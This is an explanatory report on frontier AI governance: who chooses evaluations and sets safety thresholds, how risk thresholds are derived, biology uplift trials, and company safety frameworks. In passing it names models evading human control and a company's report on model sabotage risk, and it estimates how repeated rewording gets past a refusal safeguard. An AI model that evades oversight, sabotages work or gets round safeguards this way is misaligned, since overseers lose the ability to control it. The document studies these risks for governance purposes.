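# Who sets frontier AI evaluation methods and safety thresholds, and the role of technical standards bodies

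## Who does what in frontier AI evaluation and standards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, somebody has to decide whether it is too dangerous for the public to have. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. If one shows that a model can find and exploit software flaws about as well as a skilled hacker, somebody has to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, delay the release, or cancel it. A threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which a result triggers a stated duty or decision.

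In mid-2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, seems to have run its own tests only days before Anthropic's model went offline, and the results apparently had little influence. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people the president listens to, including advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Commerce Department took the formal action.

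So one group of people ran the tests and another made the decision. This is fairly common, but it helps to separate the tasks before asking who should do each one.

### Four jobs

Take an invented result: a model completes 12 out of 40 hacking tasks.

Someone has to choose which harms, such as hacking, to test AI models for. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, gave four examples of dangerous capability: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing tailored disinformation, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes CAISI's core work as covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but does not include disinformation.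 *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that some analysts have criticised government testing institutes for this kind of specialisation, which they think may neglect fairness and bias. Measurement can't settle this dispute, because it is about which harms matter most and which of them a testing body should take on.

Designing the test is a separate job, which involves choosing the tasks, the tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards stay on. CAISI said in a May 2026 announcement that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a model measures what it could do for someone who had got round its protections. An ordinary user of the released product might get far less out of it, so two honest evaluations of the same model can give very different results.

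Someone also has to set the level that triggers action, because a score of 12 out of 40 doesn't by itself show whether 12 is high. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that it was not clear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" should fall. The right level depends on how much harm people will tolerate and on what action it triggers. A threshold for extra monitoring can reasonably be lower than one for a ban.

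The last of the four jobs is deciding whether a particular model has reached the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 15 tasks and the model completes 12. Four of its failures may have come from broken test software, or it might have reached 15 with better tools. Someone has to judge whether the result stands, so even this job, which looks the most mechanical of the four, involves discretion.

Official documents can blur the difference between setting a threshold and deciding which models exceed it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and to "determine the threshold" above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA),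 the US electronic intelligence agency. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes this to mean that the Director makes the final decision on each model. The wording fits setting the threshold at least as well, since the threshold is the only thing the preceding sentence directs anyone to determine. The order leaves it unclear whether the Director has one of these powers or both.

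The table shows who does each job as of late 2026. In the row on legislatures, a compute threshold is a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Body | Which harms count | The test | The trigger level | The verdict on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Choose them in their own safety frameworks | Design and run their own | Set their own | Usually decide for themselves |
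| Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR | Choose what to study | Design and run tests | Can propose one | Give an opinion |
| Government institutes, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Choose testing priorities within their mandate | Design and run tests | Have no power to impose one | Report findings that nobody has to act on |
| Formal standards bodies, such as ISO | Describe risks in general terms | Can standardise methods and vocabulary | Could write one into a standard | No role |
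| Legislatures | Name them in statutes | Leave it to others | Set compute thresholds for who falls under the law | Leave it to regulators and courts |
| Intelligence agencies, chiefly the NSA | Cyber only, under the 2026 order | Help build the classified benchmark | NSA Director, on the plainer reading | Unclear |

Only the companies do all four jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, likewise describes an industry that largely polices itself. The government institutes have expertise but no authority. Araujo and colleagues treat the absence of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan. Transformer writes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it appears to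 have more influence because it feeds into other regulators' work and has close links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence services. A change of government or personnel could remove that influence.

The table has no separate row for the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic because export control is an older power, which can be used even if no one has done the third job.

### What kind of document, and whom it binds

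People in this field use the word "standard" loosely. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, uses it in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* to mean any detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough. He distinguishes this from a technical standard, which a standards-setting organisation has formally adopted. Either can exist without the other. Some safety questions may be too hard to state precisely enough for a formal text, and many formal texts are paywalled and have few readers. Araujo and colleagues also distinguish institutes that develop voluntary procedures, as in Japan and the US, from bodies like the EU's AI Office, whose standards feed into regulation.

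For most purposes it is enough to ask who adopted a document and what happens to a company that ignores it.

A safety framework is a company's published account of its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. The company adopts the framework itself and can rewrite it. Unless a law requires the company to follow it, the main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. Groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, publish best-practice guides. These guides can make companies' methods more alike, but they have no legal force.

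A formal standard is a document that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts under published procedures for consensus and voting. It too is voluntary at first, but gains force when a contract, regulator or statute refers to it. A harmonised standard is a European standard requested by the European Commission. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

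The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that the EU's AI Act called for. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties under the Act. A company that declines must show compliance by other means. The Act binds every company within its scope, whether or not it signs the code, and companies can be fined for breaking the Act.

The White House executive order binds federal agencies rather than developers. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it, and the order expressly states that the section containing this arrangement does not authorize mandatory licensing.

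Brundage points out that even without a legal requirement, insurers, investors and government purchasing departments can reward companies for following a standard. A voluntary guide that an insurer requires may change companies' behaviour more than an unenforced law. He would still prefer a federal law with fines, alongside these incentives. He also argues that standards and incentives do little good without evidence that companies comply, which might come from published results, outside assessors or protected whistleblowers.

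### Terms from political science

Scholars had studied experts who make rules long before AI safety institutes existed, and a few of their terms are useful here.

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence, and what policy should achieve. The standard definition comes from the political scientist Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expertise and international cooperation. He uses the example of the ozone layer to show how such a network gains influence. Governments faced a hypothesised threat to an invisible layer of gas and could not work out their own interests without help, so they turned to specialists who could explain the causes. Those specialists identified particular policies and framed the issue for negotiation, so governments bargained over the problem as the experts had defined it.

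Readers often overlook that members of an epistemic community, as Haas defines it, also share values, which give them a reason to act. They are therefore not neutral technicians. Not every group of experts qualifies, and one article in the same issue examined how banking regulators differed from the other cases. Haas also accepted that the distribution of power between states limits how far governments follow expert preferences. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had not developed much since Haas wrote, partly because most researchers had studied only groups of scientists.

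Shared employers are weak evidence that AI evaluators form such a community, because Haas's definition depends on shared beliefs. People in the field do move within a small group of organisations. Jade Leung was at OpenAI when she co-wrote the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation, and she is now chief technology officer of UK AISI and the prime minister's AI adviser. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at CAISI.

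Depoliticisation means moving a contested choice out of open political decision, or presenting it as a matter of fact. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, traces the usual definition to Peter Burnham, who in 2001 described a form of statecraft that places the political character of a decision "at one remove". The familiar example is a government that hands control of interest rates to an independent central bank. Borrowers and savers still gain or lose, but ministers can treat the rate as a matter for experts. *Rethinking Depoliticisation* offers a broader definition, covering any narrowing of democratic politics that constrains choice over matters of public concern. Under that definition, no minister has to plan depoliticisation, and a habit of calling thresholds "technical" might be enough to produce it.

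According to two unnamed former officials in the ABC News story, CAISI staff have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability more narrowly and usefully than everyday speech, where the word covers nearly everything good about government. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and it must be possible for the actor to face consequences, whether or not it does. The standard example is a minister before parliament, whose members can question the minister and ultimately call for a resignation.

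Transparency does not meet this test of accountability, because when a company posts its evaluation results online, no one in particular can demand an answer from it. Consultation does not meet it either, because inviting comments on a draft threshold gives people a say beforehand, while accountability, for Bovens, comes after the fact.

Legitimacy, the broadest of these ideas, concerns why people should accept a rule they did not choose. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, distinguishes three grounds. People may accept a rule because they or their representatives took part in making it (input legitimacy), because it works (output legitimacy), or because those who made it followed a competent, open and fair procedure ("throughput" legitimacy). Schmidt took the first two from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf and added the third. Strong input legitimacy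 can sometimes make up for weak output legitimacy, and vice versa. Schmidt argues that a good procedure, by contrast, will hardly persuade the public to accept bad results, although a corrupt or biased one can discredit a rule that works well.

If the NSA's classified benchmark reliably catches dangerous models, its results are a reason to accept it, even if its procedures are not. Secrecy may even help, since an adversary who could study the benchmark might learn which attacks the government can detect. Hickok objects to the procedures. She finds no requirement for unclassified reports to Congress, no role for the government's own auditors, and no way for outside researchers to learn how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Outsiders can't easily check the results either, so for now they must largely take the benchmark's reliability on trust.

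### From Bletchley to late 2026

- November 2023: the UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and the UK and US announce AI safety institutes.
- February 2024: Japan founds the third institute of what Araujo and colleagues call the first wave.
- May 2024: at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk.
- August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force.
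- June 2025: the Trump administration renames the US institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety".
- July 2025: the US AI Action Plan gives CAISI the lead on national-security evaluations, according to Tom's Hardware; the EU's Code of Practice appears the same month.
- April 2026: the White House removes CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job.
- May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a total of more than 40 evaluations.
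- May 2026: the agency that houses CAISI drops "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, which has about 280 members and no public meeting records, as reported in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.
- June 2026: President Trump signs the order on classified cyber benchmarks, and his administration stops CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer.
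- August 2026: the White House finalises its voluntary testing framework, which was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- September 2026: Trump asks leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact.
- November 2026: CAISI, by now renamed CAISSI, still has no permanent head, ABC News reports.

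## What a safety threshold is made of

Anyone setting a threshold must first choose what to measure. This can be the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, the risk it creates, or the harm that follows its release. Each of these is closer to what people care about than the one before it, but harder to measure in time to act on.

### Compute, capability, risk and outcome

A compute threshold is the easiest to apply because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure without testing the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and proposes using it only as a filter to pick out models for closer inspection. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has roughly this role, as did the threshold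 of 10^26 in a since-rescinded US order. The filter can miss dangerous models when training becomes more efficient. For example, if cleaner training data lets a company build an equally capable model with half the compute, the new model may fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous as the old one.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a weapon. Companies mostly use this kind because they can compare evaluation results with it. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely this was. Neglecting likelihood tends to make thresholds too strict. Weak testing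 has the opposite effect, since a model with a dangerous capability may pass if testers fail to elicit it.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. This is much closer to what people want to control, but the risk is hard to estimate because there have been few AI disasters to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them, so neither has all the information needed for a good estimate.

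An outcome threshold is crossed when something happens in the world, such as a certain number of deaths, the theft of a certain sum of money, or a near miss, so it doesn't require a forecast. This can work well for a common harm like fraud, because losses build up gradually and a government can step in partway. In a rare catastrophe, the threshold is crossed after people have died. Investigators also have to work out whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model, which may be impossible.

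### The case for risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, don't think anyone should rely on a single kind of threshold. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, use this to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release.

One reason is consistency. A company that sets its biology and hacking thresholds separately might accept many more expected deaths from one risk than from the other without noticing. Expressing both thresholds in the same unit exposes the mismatch. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the risks would bring this benefit even without a threshold.

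They also want the limit in writing before the results come in. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, however high it is. A fixed limit makes that harder, but it also gives the company more reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an attack into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and asking different assessors about each, so that none of them knows what answer the company needs. The company might still choose the assessors, so regulators may have to check the results against their own estimates.

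Another argument for risk thresholds is that they let companies find the cheapest safeguards that work, and regulators don't have to prescribe methods that may be out of date a year later.

The main objection is that the estimates are too poor for this purpose. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and UK AISI held a workshop on thresholds at the AI Action Summit, where nuclear and aviation representatives met AI companies. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants pointed out that frontier models change constantly and have so many uses that past incidents are a poor guide. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. This is a fair reply about novelty, but it is less convincing about the number of uses, since a power station has one purpose and engineers can list most of the ways it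 might fail.

Koessler and colleagues largely accept the objection. Until estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a threshold might require a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of automatically blocking a release.

Companies accept some level of risk every time they release a model, whether or not they name a figure. They can't avoid that choice even if, as critics can object, nobody will agree on how much risk to accept because deciding means putting a value on human lives, including future ones. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the figure, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the company.

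### From tolerated deaths to a capability limit

An invented example shows how the derivation works. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths without the model is:

20 attempts × 1/10,000 × 10,000 deaths = 20 deaths a year

Now suppose a new model multiplies each attempt's chance of success by *m*. Expected deaths rise to 20 × *m*, so the extra deaths are 20 × (*m* − 1). If society tolerates *T* extra expected deaths a year, the model is acceptable as long as:

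*m* ≤ 1 + *T*/20

The model may multiply the chance of success by at most 1.5 if society tolerates 10 extra deaths, or by at most 6 if it tolerates 100. This limit is a capability threshold, because testers can try to measure how much a model helps.

| Input | In the example | What kind of input it is |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | Deaths from one kind of attack, within a year | Value choice |
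| Attempts a year | 20 | Estimate |
| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 10,000 | Estimate |
| Deaths per successful attack | 10,000 | Estimate |
| What "without the model" means | Rivals' models may or may not be available | Value choice |
| Extra deaths tolerated | 10 or 100 | Value choice |
| How much the model raises success | Testers measure it and compare it with the limit | Estimate |

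These inputs are all estimates. A trial can measure how many participants finished a task, for example, but applying that result to real attackers produces another estimate.

The estimates can matter as much as the value choices. Suppose the tolerance stays at 10 deaths but an expert thinks attackers succeed only 1 time in 100,000. The baseline falls to 2 deaths a year, and the limit rises from 1.5 times to 6 times. Assuming that attackers succeed one-tenth as often raises the limit exactly as much as tolerating ten times as many deaths. A company could therefore get a looser threshold by lowering its estimate of attackers' success, without having to defend a higher death toll. Outsiders would have to notice the changed estimate and know enough about attackers to dispute it.

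The formula also assumes the number of attempts stays at 20, but a helpful model might encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled and the chance of success rose by half, expected deaths would reach 60 a year, which is 40 more than before and four times the stricter tolerance. A test of how well people perform with the model wouldn't detect the extra attempts, because the testers recruit the participants.

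A threshold for added risk also needs a baseline, which Koessler and colleagues note could be a world with no AI, a world with everyone's current models, or something in between. Suppose expected deaths start at 20 a year, and regulators let each new model add 10 to the level on its release day. After five models, expected deaths reach 70 a year, even though every model passed. A baseline that includes the models rivals are expected to release is worse still, because each company could excuse a reckless release by predicting that its rivals will be reckless too.

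The limit of 1.5 times shouldn't be applied to other dangers either. For an attack with a baseline of 2,000 expected deaths, it would allow 1,000 more. This is why Koessler and colleagues want tolerances set in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Twenty expected deaths a year here means one attack that kills 10,000 people about every 500 years. Some people would consider that worse than 20 separate deaths every year, and Dutch nuclear regulators build in this kind of aversion to large accidents, but the formula above treats the two as equal. The attack's rarity would also make an outcome threshold nearly useless, because a decade with no successful attack is likely with or without the model. The chance is about 98% without the model, and would still be about 89% with a model that made success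 six times likelier.

Many industries use two risk thresholds, and a regulator could do the same with 10 and 100. A company could release a model freely if it added fewer than 10 expected deaths, and not at all if it added more than 100. In between, the company would have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions cost grossly more than they were worth.

### What a biology trial can contribute

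Testers might measure the multiplier by giving a model to some people and not to others. This was worth trying in early 2025 because OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the researchers involved recalled in a post for METR (2026). But it was unclear whether the model could help a beginner in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together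 resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.

The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The models helped somewhat more with getting started. For 21 of the 22 steps within the tasks, a larger share of people with the models than without them reached the step.

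Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure.

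If a real attack were a single step like one of these tasks, a factor of 1.4 would stay under both limits in the invented example, adding 8 expected deaths a year. But suppose the attack has five steps, and the model makes success at each step 1.4 times as likely, independently of the others. The combined factor is 1.4^5, or about 5.4, which adds about 88 expected deaths a year. That exceeds the limit of 1.5 and is just under the limit of 6. The same estimate can therefore pass or fail a limit depending on how someone models the attack.

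The trial gives some reason to doubt the compounded figure. If the effects multiplied, a factor of 1.4 on each of the three core tasks would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32 for completing all three, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the effects assumes that the tasks are independent, which is a strong assumption because a careful person who passes one step is more likely to pass the next, with or without AI. Success at growing cells also could not have risen by more than a factor of about 1.8, because about 55% of the internet-only group already succeeded at it.

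However, neither 1.4 nor 1.32 was measured under the conditions of a real attack. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Participants couldn't study at home. All of them were novices, but trained biologists may be a greater concern because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers.

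The trial was also too small, given how few participants finished. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

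Later work suggests that it is also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them by hand. The original records appeared to show that 56 people with AI had chosen correctly but only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that poor manual skill was the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those who had a chance of succeeding did so. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. It would be reasonable to expect a larger effect if the trial were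 repeated with 2026 models, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat.

Some newer studies involve no laboratory work. In one, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. An evaluator who used 4.16 as the multiplier would fail the model under the stricter limit. But as the laboratory trial showed, accurate answers on a computer don't necessarily mean that a novice can grow a virus.

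Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. The comparison makes sense for judging what Beam's release would add when Kimi K3 is already available. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion seems too strong for a trial with few participants, one significant outlier and no laboratory test of the plans. Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

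Even a perfect trial would not show how laboratory performance translates into risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected a lot to go wrong between the laboratory and the outbreak. If risk rose in a straight line from no effect to the forecasters' estimate, a laboratory factor of 1.4 would add only about 2 expected deaths a year in the invented example, and the stricter limit would allow a factor of 3. However, experts and superforecasters had earlier predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks, so their judgement on the harder question of outbreak risk deserves some caution.

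### Acting without being sure

Someone still has to decide what to do with a very uncertain result, such as an estimate of 1.4 with a wide margin of error. Let *P* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let *C_false* be the loss from acting when the model has not crossed it, and *C_miss* the loss from failing to act when it has.

If a regulator acts, there is a probability of 1 − *P* that this was needless, so the expected cost is (1 − *P*) × *C_false*. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is *P* × *C_miss*. Acting is the cheaper option when:

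*P* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*)

If missing a real danger is as bad as acting on a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability exceeds 1%. At that threshold, being unable to rule out danger is nearly enough to justify action, and AI companies have made some decisions on that basis.

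Suppose the limit is the stricter 1.5, and a typical task in the trial stands in for the whole attack. The interval published by Hong and colleagues then implies roughly a 40% chance that the true factor is over the limit, assuming a bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. A regulator who thought the two mistakes equally bad would let the model through. One who thought a miss twice as bad would act, because the probability needed to justify acting drops from 50% to 33%. The two regulators could reach different decisions even if they agreed on every number from the trial and on tolerating 10 deaths.

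*C_false* might include delayed medical research, lost revenue, and an advantage for a less careful competitor. *C_miss* is mostly deaths. Comparing the two is a value choice, separate from deciding how many deaths to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues would build a larger margin of safety into the threshold itself when the harm is severe and irreversible. That's sensible, but officials who lower the threshold for this reason and also demand near-certainty that a model is below it risk counting the same caution twice.

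Under this rule, a threshold for extra testing can also be lower than one for a ban, because *C_false* is much smaller for a needless month of tests than for a cancelled release.

### What experts think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what experts want from thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Among those who gave their sector, 26% worked in academia, 24% in the public sector, 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society. Nearly a third lived in the United States, and another 30% in Britain or France. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation, which closed on 1 October, drew 45 participants.

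Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

Respondents only weakly supported using compute thresholds to pick out models for further scrutiny (0.28), and they disagreed with each other more on this statement than on any other. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against it (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Only about 25 respondents came from the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Respondents agreed much more firmly (1.20) that compute alone shouldn't decide whether a model is too dangerous.

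Respondents supported using risk thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22). They were less supportive of using them to set capability thresholds (0.56), which Koessler and colleagues consider the most important use. The average was exactly 0 for a strict rule against releasing any model over the risk threshold. But respondents strongly supported further scrutiny of a model that crosses a risk threshold (1.49), which fits the rule for acting under uncertainty.

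Respondents opposed having companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and, more mildly, governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Support for input from the general public was weaker (0.66), and some respondents doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. Technical knowledge matters for estimating how often attacks succeed, but it helps much less in deciding whether a threshold should be 10 deaths or 100.

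The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they are. In the consultation, which used open questions, a few respondents opposed compute thresholds outright. The survey also took several definitions from the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, which Schuett co-wrote. The way the survey presented the types of threshold may therefore partly explain the agreement that each has its own purpose.

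## How AI companies write and revise their own thresholds

Experts in the 2024 survey strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone, but a few months earlier governments had asked companies to do roughly that. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments mentioned input from "trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate, but they gave nobody the power to reject a threshold as too loose.

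Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in late 2023, so Seoul largely spread an existing practice to other companies.

### From a worry to a verdict

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the procedure in unusual detail. The company first chooses which dangers to track. Each must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be measurable, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI moved persuasion, which did not meet the criteria, out of the framework. It put nuclear weapons on a list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings. A danger can therefore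 rank lower because it is hard to test, even if it is just as severe.

Staff then write a threat scenario, which for biology is a terrorist group using a known pathogen or chemical. They work out what a model would have to be able to do to make the scenario much more likely, and choose tests for those abilities. OpenAI's biology tests follow an attacker from the first idea to the release of the weapon. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind uses a similar "alert threshold" to get a warning before its next round of tests.

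The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools they have. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may later find a better way to use it.

When a model scores high, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed it, the SAG also judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendation.

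| Step | Who decides at OpenAI | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | The company, using its own criteria | The criteria and the list of risks |
| Write the threat scenario | Staff draft it and the SAG approves it | A short summary |
| State the capability | The company | The full wording |
| Pick the tests | Staff | Descriptions in published safety reports |
| Set the early-warning score | The company, before testing | No figures in the framework |
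| Run the tests | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Selected results |
| Judge the result | The SAG | The verdict and some of the reasons |
| Sign off | Leadership, with a board committee overseeing | The decision |
| Publish | The company | Whatever the company doesn't redact |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) relies less on fixed tests. The company stopped specifying them in October 2024 because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Staff must now argue their case from all the evidence. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

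This is more flexible, but it makes it harder to show that the company has broken its own rules, because no particular score counts as a failure. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its page of policy updates that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

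Outsiders see Anthropic's reasoning mainly through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, and the public version must disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic has to commission an outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has significant redactions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which appoints some of Anthropic's directors) can each declare the redactions significant. The trust can also request a review at any time.

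Both companies have other documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers its legal duties in California and the EU, and overlaps with the voluntary framework.

### Four definitions of biological danger

The companies describe similar biological risks, but they measure them differently and attach very different consequences to them. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from frameworks they published in September and August 2025, respectively.

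| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What the highest threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | It can "functionally substitute for" the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Protections at least as strong as at the lower threshold, covering more uses |
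| OpenAI | It gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | It lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | It helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | A company body must accept the case for safety before general release |
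| xAI | It answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries | None | The model fails xAI's criterion for release |

Only xAI states a number, which measures how well its safeguards work rather than how dangerous the model is. An advantage of this number is that outsiders with access to the model and the queries could check it. But the result depends on which queries xAI chooses, and safeguards that let through just under 1 in 20 dangerous requests may not stop someone persistent. If a model answers 4% of dangerous requests, and each rewording has an independent chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has about a 56% chance of getting an answer. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts are unlikely to be independent. The number also doesn't measure how much one answer would help an attacker.

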